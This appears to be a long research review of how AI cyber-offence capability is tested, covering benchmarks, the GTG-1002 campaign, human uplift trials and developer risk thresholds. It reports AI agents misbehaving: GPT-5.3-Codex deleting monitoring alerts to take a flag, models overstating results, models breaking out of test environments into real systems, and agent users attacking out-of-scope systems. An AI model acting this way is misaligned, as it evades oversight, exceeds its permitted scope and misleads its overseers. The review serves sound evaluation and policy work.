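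Liu, Huang and colleagues tested seven leading models on PACEbench in 2025. The models struggled with the more complex scenarios, and none got past a firewall. They concluded that models did not yet pose a general threat as attackers. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it no longer describes the best models. Zero Energy also had automated defences, and they stopped neither of the Astra models. Those defences differed from PACEbench's firewalls, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved against any one defence.

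The design of PACEbench is still useful, even though its scores are old. If the same flaw appears with and without a firewall, the difference in success rates shows how much the firewall helps. Zero Energy has all its controls in place at once, so its results can't show which ones slowed the models down. A company deciding what to buy would learn more from comparing results with and without a particular defense.

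### A live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues tested agents on a large university's real network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten cybersecurity professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS searched it for vulnerabilities. ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which one agent directs others, writes their instructions as the work develops, and has their findings checked before reporting them.

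ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. The existing agents mostly did worse than the professionals. Some of these agents used models as strong as those in ARTEMIS, so the scaffold probably accounts for much of the difference. A poor result on a real network, as on a CTF, can therefore be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

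Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester. The agent could also investigate several machines at once. It reported more false weaknesses than the human testers did, and it had trouble with graphical interfaces. False reports hardly matter in a CTF, where a program rejects a wrong flag at once. On a real network, someone has to check whether a reported weakness exists, and an attacker who acts on a false report may waste time or attract attention.

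The study is the best evidence here that agents can cope with the size and disorder of a real network. Nobody had planted vulnerabilities or made sure that there were any. The study is weaker evidence about defended networks, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked. Participants also only had to find and demonstrate vulnerabilities, not carry an attack through to a harmful goal.

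The ranking is less certain than the general finding, because it comes from one network and ten people and depends on how the scoring weighs a few difficult discoveries against many easy ones. A different university or scoring formula could have moved ARTEMIS several places. But an agent far below professional standard would have been unlikely to come second under any sensible formula. ARTEMIS used models from 2025, which were much weaker than those AISI tested a year later.

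### Evidence from actual attacks

Real attacks have none of the artificial features of a test. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign that the company had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude models as agents to attack roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

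The campaign took place about seven months before AISI reported that any model had finished The Last Ones. Models could therefore contribute to real intrusions while they were still failing to finish that range. People could step in at the difficult points, so the attackers didn't need an agent that could complete every step alone. They also tried about 30 organisations, so they didn't need to succeed against any particular one.

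The model also often overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS's false reports are a milder form of the same problem. In a CTF or a range, the scoring program checks the agent's claims, so a success rate doesn't show how much work it would take to identify the false ones.

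Models have since reached real systems without any attacker directing them to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents confirm that some real systems have openings an agent can find and use. They provide little evidence about well-defended systems, because a model that leaves its test environment is most likely to get into whatever is easiest to enter.

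By late September, software makers had been releasing security updates at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

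These statements conflict less than they seem to. Organisations may take weeks to discover an intrusion, report it and work out that AI was involved, so an increase that began in September could become visible only in November. The earlier statements also compared attacks with the number of newly found vulnerabilities. The attacks in the later report used well-known vulnerabilities, and such attacks can increase whether or not anyone finds new ones.

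The NCSC attributes the rise to software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Security professionals originally designed this software for authorised tests. One widely discussed tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The agency says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability but make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

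The attacks in the autumn reports resemble The Last Ones, with its common weaknesses, much more than Zero Energy, where the models had to do original research. They therefore support the test results on The Last Ones much better. This pattern would be expected if most attackers use cheap open models, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy. The reports therefore don't confirm the Zero Energy results or give a reason to doubt them.

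Reports of attacks also can't show how often an agent succeeds. Suppose one group of attackers tries to break into 100 companies and succeeds 30% of the time, while another tries 10,000 and succeeds 0.3% of the time. Each group breaks into 30 companies. If the failed attempts go unnoticed, the two records look the same, although a company that the first group targets is 100 times as likely to be breached. A rise in reported intrusions could mean that agents have improved, or only that more people are using them.

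Some successes also go unseen, since an intruder who steals information without disrupting anything may never be discovered. The most skilful agents would be the least likely to appear in the record. Even when a company discovers an intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether an AI agent, an ordinary automated tool or a fast human was responsible. The official figures could therefore be too low for the attacks that would best show whether results on the hardest tests carry over to real systems.

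GTG-1002 is unusual because Anthropic saw the campaign from the attackers' side. Anthropic could count both the organisations the group tried to enter and those it succeeded in entering, which gives at least a rough success rate. A developer can do this only for attackers who use its own service. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, the developer has no such record, and the victims' logs may be the only trace of failed attempts. Organisations could supply some of the missing evidence by keeping and sharing records of blocked intrusions, if they could tell which ones came from AI agents.

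## Do the tests show how much AI helps a human attacker?

A model's own success rate does not show how much it helps a person, because that also depends on the person. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves 60% of a set of challenges by itself. Someone who could already solve those challenges would at most save time by using it. A beginner who can't describe the problem properly might solve only 20% with the model's help. A skilled user who notices when the model is stuck and redirects it might solve 80%, more than either could alone.

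AI companies' risk categories often cover models that help human attackers as well as models that attack independently. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's "High" category includes models that could meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* illustrates progress using scores from models working alone on capture-the-flag challenges. These scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

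### How researchers measure uplift

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps an attacker is a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Researchers record each participant's skill, then randomly assign people at each skill level to work with or without AI. Everyone gets the same tasks and time limit. The uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. If participants could choose their own group, the more skilled ones might choose AI more often, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

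The difference can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a primary term because the term doesn't specify the study's design, the effect researchers are estimating, or the direction of that effect.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Real attackers don't volunteer, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. The tasks also have to be realistic. One interviewee working on a cyber study said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A trial can cover only a few ways of attacking, so finding no uplift on those doesn't rule it out on others.

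Keeping the comparison fair is also difficult. Many ordinary tools now include AI, and people in the control group may secretly use a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of them did so and benefited fully. A true uplift of 20 points would then look like 16. Researchers can reduce cheating by lending out restricted laptops or blocking websites. The model may also change during the study. The interviewee on the cyber study had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, so early and late participants could have received different help.

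Participants' experience with AI also affects how much it helps them. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from it today but much more after six months of practice. A trial therefore measures how much a particular model helps people with a particular level of experience.

### Costs and sample sizes

In January 2025, the UK government awarded RAND Europe a £692,955 contract for a series of cyber uplift studies, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a public procurement site. If that contract paid only for the 157-person trial that RAND later published, the trial cost about £4,400 per participant. Find a Tender, another procurement site, lists a £5 million contract for recruiting and paying participants in uplift studies and other kinds of research. Each uplift study is expected to involve about 200 people working for roughly four hours.

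Time can be a bigger obstacle to running a trial than money. METR (2026) describes a biology trial with 153 participants that took the full attention of four people for over a year, though it says later trials could be faster. It also says cost is less of a barrier than people might assume.

Even a trial of that size can easily miss a moderate effect, because each participant contributes only one success or failure per task. Suppose 20% of people complete an attack without AI. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 1,100 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

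*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Detecting the rise from 20% to 25% would then take about 1,800 people per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. A study with 55 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% only if the rise is at least about 24 points. A statistically insignificant result from such a study leaves open whether the model helps.

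### RAND's trial with human participants

The UK's AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and more technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours for challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots available in August 2025, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

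The estimates of how much AI helped participants complete a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An uplift of 18 points would be important if it were real. But suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% completed the chain without AI and 38% with it (invented figures that give the same uplift). The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points, which is consistent with either a model that doesn't help at all or one that almost triples the completion rate. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

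Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started. AI may have given novices some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue. Such help could lead more people to attempt attacks, even if few of them finish.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

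Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. An attacker using an equally capable open model that doesn't refuse might gain more.

### The same challenges with AI agents

In June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a test of AI agents on the same challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

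| | Human trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Available in August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | Chatbots that gave advice | An agent that ran commands itself |
| Person's role | Carrying out the attack | Starting the agent and dealing with stuck processes |
| People involved | 157 recruited participants | RAND's researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

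The model, the tools and the person's role all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could measure the effect of the newer models by running the 2025 models in Claude Code as well. They could measure the effect of the tools by giving Opus 4.6 to two groups of novices, one as a chatbot and the other in Claude Code. Comparing novices with experts who use the same agent would show how much the operator's skill still matters.

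RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is a strong inference, but still an inference, because no novices took part in the retest. In the human trial, almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, which provides a baseline that most tests of agents lack. If novices can run the agent as the researchers did, their uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points. A trial with ten novices in each group could confirm an effect that large.

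In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest. They also ran four agent scaffolds with three Claude models on the contest's 17 challenges, all new. The best of these 12 combinations cost about $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

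Poor prompts and missing context often limited the human participants more than the model's reasoning did. The agents avoided this problem by writing their own prompts, so reducing the person's role probably helped in RAND's retest too. Tang and colleagues also found large differences between scaffolds, but every scaffold did badly with a weaker model, so better models and better tools probably both contributed to RAND's result.

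### A trial with penetration testers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network with an outer section open to the internet and internal sections behind it. Participants scored points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for severe ones. The researchers also ran the AI agent once by itself.

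| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had the higher score. AI raised the share of people who got into the internal network from 15% to 65%, an increase of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 24 to 76, ignoring the pairing). Forty participants were enough to detect an effect this large. The AI cost only about $7.50 per person.

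The agent alone scored higher than the average person in either group, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application in the outer section. A participant whose agent got stuck on the same application told it to try a different one, which led into the internal network. This suggests that people can supply judgement the agent lacks, though a single failed run is weak evidence that the agent needed a person.

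People working without AI achieved some things that nobody with AI did. The highest individual score without AI was 158, compared with 135 with AI. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the AI group missed, one of them critical. People using the same model tended to take the same route, and 12 of the 13 who got inside entered through the same application. Fixing that application might have stopped most of them on this network.

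Using AI also created more work. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by people with AI, compared with about 19% of those from people without it. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but unnecessary activity might alert a security team.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

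RAND's estimates for the easiest chain suggest that novices gain more from AI, while contest results suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even among strong teams, AI was not always an advantage. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams in Hack The Box's tests were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

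Task difficulty could explain the apparent conflict between RAND's trial and the contest. If experts already complete an easy task 90% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points, while novices have much more room to improve. On a hard task, novices may not know what to ask for or when the AI is wrong, so experts may gain more.

Tang and colleagues found that some people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while people with more hacking knowledge but little AI experience solved few challenges. The study had only 41 participants, so these groups were very small and the result is only suggestive. If agents need less direction, as in RAND's retest, hacking knowledge should matter less, and novices may gain the most even on hard tasks.

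### What offence-only tests leave out

RAND points out that AI may also be helping defenders, which offence-only tests such as CTFs don't measure. Suppose attackers get into 30% of the networks they target, and defenders stop half of those intrusions before they do harm, so 15% of attacks succeed. If AI doubles the attackers' break-in rate to 60% but also helps defenders stop three quarters of intrusions, 15% of attacks still succeed. In this invented example, a test could correctly find that AI doubles the break-in rate even though the overall risk hasn't changed.

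There is some evidence that AI helps defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people on detecting either phishing messages or intrusions. With AI, people raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that required more human work gave more conclusive results. Defenders may therefore need skilled staff to benefit fully from AI.

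These studies don't show that the gains for defenders cancel out those for attackers. Even if the gains cancelled out on average, attackers could look for organisations that haven't adopted the new tools. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares the two sides more directly by testing AI on both attacking and repairing the same software, then checking whether the repairs hold up against new attacks. It doesn't include a security team responding to an intrusion.

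RAND therefore wants tests against active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. In June, it warned that simulated networks without such defenders might soon become too easy. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December the Astra models had beaten Zero Energy.

RAND acknowledges that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive. To measure the overall effect of AI, researchers would have to decide at random whether each side gets it, then compare all four combinations. Each result would require human attackers and defenders, so a trial large enough to detect a moderate effect would be even harder to run than RAND's.

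## What evidence is enough to say that a model can, or cannot, support a real attack?

The claim that a model can support a real attack has at least five versions, ranging from the weakest, that the model solves tasks like those in a test, to the strongest, that it increases the harm attackers do. Each version needs its own kind of evidence, and many mistakes come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

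| Claim | Test design that can support it | Inference that often fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves tasks like these | Many new challenges, repeated attempts, and checks on how the agent got each flag | From high scores on separate tasks to completing a whole attack |
| It completes an attack on a weakly defended test network | Complete runs on ranges such as The Last Ones | From success on one network to success against most small companies |
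| It completes an attack on a hardened target | Zero Energy, or attempts on current software with all its protections on | From getting past automated defences to getting past a security team |
| It gives attackers meaningful help | Randomised trials of people working with and without AI | From the model's own score to the user's gain |
| It raises expected harm | No single test; a risk model that also uses data on attackers, defenders and losses | From greater ability to greater damage |

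A hardened target is a system with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The first three claims concern a model working alone, and each is usually harder to satisfy than the one before. The fourth doesn't depend on them. For example, the GTG-1002 attackers benefited from AI before any model was known to have finished The Last Ones.

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. Hacking tests mainly provide evidence about the share that succeed. In an invented example, if attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If a cheap model raises the number of attempts to 5,000 and only 1% succeed, the expected harm rises to $2.5 million, even though each attack is half as likely to work.

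### Why a success proves more than a failure

One verified success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. Failures in repeated tests may show that the success was rare, but they don't disprove it. It is harder to work out which ability the success demonstrates.

In one ExploitBench task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the browser flaw it was given. It then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of the software and used that one to take control. This result would satisfy an attacker targeting out-of-date software, but it is weak evidence that the model can develop an exploit for a flaw it hasn't seen before. OpenAI therefore thinks the model's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated.

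OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a success that depended on a mistake in the test. One of OpenAI's simulated networks locks the agent out if it sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many, but then found a key in a log that the builders had exposed by mistake. It used the key to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and took the flag. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model never passed. The early success showed that the model could find and use an opening its testers had overlooked, but it was not evidence that the model could avoid detection.

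A failure is harder to interpret than a success because it has more possible causes. It is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the evaluator tried hard to get the model's best performance, gave it enough attempts, and used tasks no harder than the claim requires.

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could improve them. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In its biology tests, OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate. On one set of 60 questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%.

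The number of attempts matters because even a fairly capable model can fail many times in a row. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex failed all 16 attempts on each of two simulated networks that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. GPT-5.3-Codex later passed both. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have failed by chance.

The difficulty of the tasks has to match the claim. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven challenges that Irregular labels "Elite" in FrontierCyber. That is a reason to doubt that the models could defeat the best-protected products, but not to doubt that they could break into an ordinary company, which may have old software and reused passwords. To rule out attacks on ordinary companies, an evaluator needs to see a model fail repeatedly on targets that are easier to break into than an ordinary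 company.

### Is success on puzzles necessary?

Some developers treat strong capture-the-flag results as a minimum requirement for judging a model dangerous. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model, calls them "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". The report is right that they aren't sufficient, because the challenges leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult.

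It is harder to defend the claim that CTF skills are necessary for a real attack. An agent that attacks alone by exploiting software does need some of them, but a person using a model can supply the skills it lacks. A model could also help an attacker with tasks that CTFs don't test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses phishing as its main case study because AI can make deceptive messages more convincing, more personal and more numerous. A model could be very good at writing such messages and still be unable to exploit a faulty program.

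A model may also have the skills and still score badly. Reflection tested Beam on 50 private challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but only 9 of the 14 easy ones, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. A general lack of skill would not produce this pattern, but luck or a scaffold that suits some tasks badly might. Reflection used its own general-purpose scaffold, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and says a better one could raise the score materially.

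Reflection still concludes that Beam is a competent assistant for routine exploitation and not an autonomous attacker, since it solved few of the long scenarios and failed the one expert challenge. Reflection also calls Beam reliable on routine tasks, which is generous because Beam failed more than a third of the easy ones. The argument that Beam can't attack alone would be stronger if a specialist scaffold had produced similar failures. This matters particularly for an open-weight model, because users can build a better scaffold or train the model further.

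Reflection's official rating of "Limited" means only that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond what comparable open models already allow. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50 challenges, so attackers could already download models at least as capable as Beam on this test. Reflection can therefore defend the rating without showing that Beam can't help an attacker.

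Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier AI models, rather than with what people can do without AI, can gradually make a growing risk seem normal. If each of five releases made attackers 15% more productive than the one before, each increase might not look material on its own, but together they would double attackers' productivity. Comparing a new model with existing ones is useful for deciding whether its release changes anything, but not for deciding whether the total risk has become too high.

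### The High threshold and a precautionary rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

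No single test directly measures whether a model can support a real attack. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a complete attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set an early-warning score on each.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
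|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using exploits | Professional-level CTFs | Same score | Same score | Isolated skills and planned routes |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Web applications only |
| Completing an attack | 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% | Too few defences and too little clutter |

The CTF score didn't change, but the share of simulated networks passed rose by 27 percentage points. In one of those networks, the agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and then attack the server. In a CTF, the agent would have been told to analyse the program, so the CTFs didn't test whether it would realise it needed to do this. Earlier models succeeded on this network only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex did everything unaided.

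OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI uses "necessary" to state a decision rule, whereas Reflection uses it to make a claim about the world. A rule that requires several passes can miss dangerous models. If a model that deserved the rating had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all three only about 73% of the time. OpenAI reduces this risk by having an internal safety group and its leadership consider other evidence.

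Scores can also fall very close to the threshold. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, each model made three attempts at 34 challenges, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes out of 102, which could easily be luck. If OpenAI based its decision on this score alone, it put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold with almost no evidence that they differed in consistency.

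GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, and OpenAI rated it High in February 2026. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule this out. There was also evidence that the model fell short, since it failed the simulated network with the alarm system and solved none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

Whether this was a reasonable decision depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and M the cost of leaving them out when the model does. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice on average if the probability that the model has the capability is greater than

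F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm (an invented ratio), the company should take precautions whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A company therefore needs much weaker evidence to justify precautions than to say that a model can do something. Readers of a safety rating need to know which standard the developer applied. In February, OpenAI disclosed that it had applied the weaker one.

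### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's higher level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

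On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. As in February, the standard was precautionary. The company paused those activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

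By 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. One piece of evidence was a new internal version of ExploitBench, with 20 serious vulnerabilities made public too recently for the model to have learned about them in training. On this test, GPT-6 Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

In another internal test, models had to break out of software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own systems. All but one of the 22 flaws were previously unknown. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI no longer uses its capture-the-flag challenges or CVE-Bench for these decisions, because the best models now score too close to the maximum.

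The most direct evidence came from attempts to attack a current browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. The model had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The first attack alone would have shown only that the model could break a less protected version of the browser. On the operating system, the model found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

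These successes show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software without human guidance. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is less certain. Irregular's outside test covered more targets, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

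Irregular's failures don't contradict OpenAI's successes, because the two teams attacked different targets and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet. The teams may also have used different criteria to separate hardened targets from fully hardened ones. But Irregular's result makes it less certain that the browser and the operating system are typical of critical systems. Irregular reaches the intermediate conclusion that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently finds and exploits serious flaws in a range of targets.

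Irregular's shorter tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is still weak at avoiding detection. It succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories, network attacks and vulnerability research, but 52% of the time in this one, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical capability mentions a security team that is watching. A model could therefore be Critical and still be caught often on a well-monitored network.

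OpenAI rated the model three months before AISI published its results on Zero Energy. These results are mainly relevant to the second Critical condition, because the agents received only an objective. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's purpose more narrowly, as testing whether a model can find and exploit an unplanned route through one company network.

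AISI tested the models without their safeguards, so the results indicate what the models can do, not what ordinary users can get from them. They are good evidence for the second condition on one unmonitored network.

### How other companies set the line

Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by January 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version they analysed, describes a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples include finding new chains of unknown flaws and organising large intrusions that are hard to detect. Tests on cyber ranges are relevant to whether a model can automate such attacks, but judging whether it can enhance them also requires evidence about people using the model.

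Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets its threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This combines the last two claims in the table at the start of this section. A score on a set of challenges can't show that a model has reached this threshold without estimates of who would use the model and how much damage they would do. Google's threshold is closer than Anthropic's to what the public cares about, but it is harder for an evaluator to measure.

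Meta links its thresholds to particular tests more closely than either of them. Among the outcomes it wants to prevent is the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. It associates this outcome with the ability to reliably solve complex CTF challenges at a professional level. GPT-5.4 solved about half of AISI's expert-level challenges but never completed The Last Ones, which is much less well defended than such a network. Meta's test would therefore tend to give evaluators an early warning. This is useful, but passing the test doesn't show that the takeover is possible.

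Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" let a company shift its threshold as models improve. Most of the thresholds also don't specify a baseline for comparison, or whether the user is a novice or an expert. All of them treat a model as either dangerous or not, without attaching probabilities.

A few companies have set numerical thresholds. The developer Magic uses a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed this figure. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold, though the threshold itself may still be wrong.

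### Turning test results into probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes it directly affects. A node might represent a model's skill, a defender's readiness or the success of an attack. Each node has a set of possible states and a table that gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that directly affect it.

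A small invented network shows how a test result affects the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can attack hardened targets. A model with that ability would pass a certain range 90% of the time, and a model without it would still pass 15% of the time, perhaps because the range is easier than a real network. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

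(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 60%

The next node is whether an attack campaign that uses the model succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is 30% if the model has the ability and 5% if it doesn't. Passing the range test then raises the campaign's overall chance of success from 10% to 20%. Failing it would have lowered the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 3%, and the campaign's chance of success from 10% to about 6%.

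The effect of a pass depends heavily on how often models without the ability also pass. If they passed 60% of the time instead of 15%, the same result would raise the probability of the ability only from 20% to 27% and the campaign's chance of success from 10% to 12%. In such a network, a test is "necessary but not sufficient" if every model with the ability passes it but some models without the ability pass too.

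A full network would use benchmark results, tests by human attackers, records of real incidents and expert opinion. It would mainly give a probability for each risk level, such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Analysts could also change one input at a time to see which matters most, or start from a harmful outcome and work backwards to its most likely causes. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few critical thresholds.

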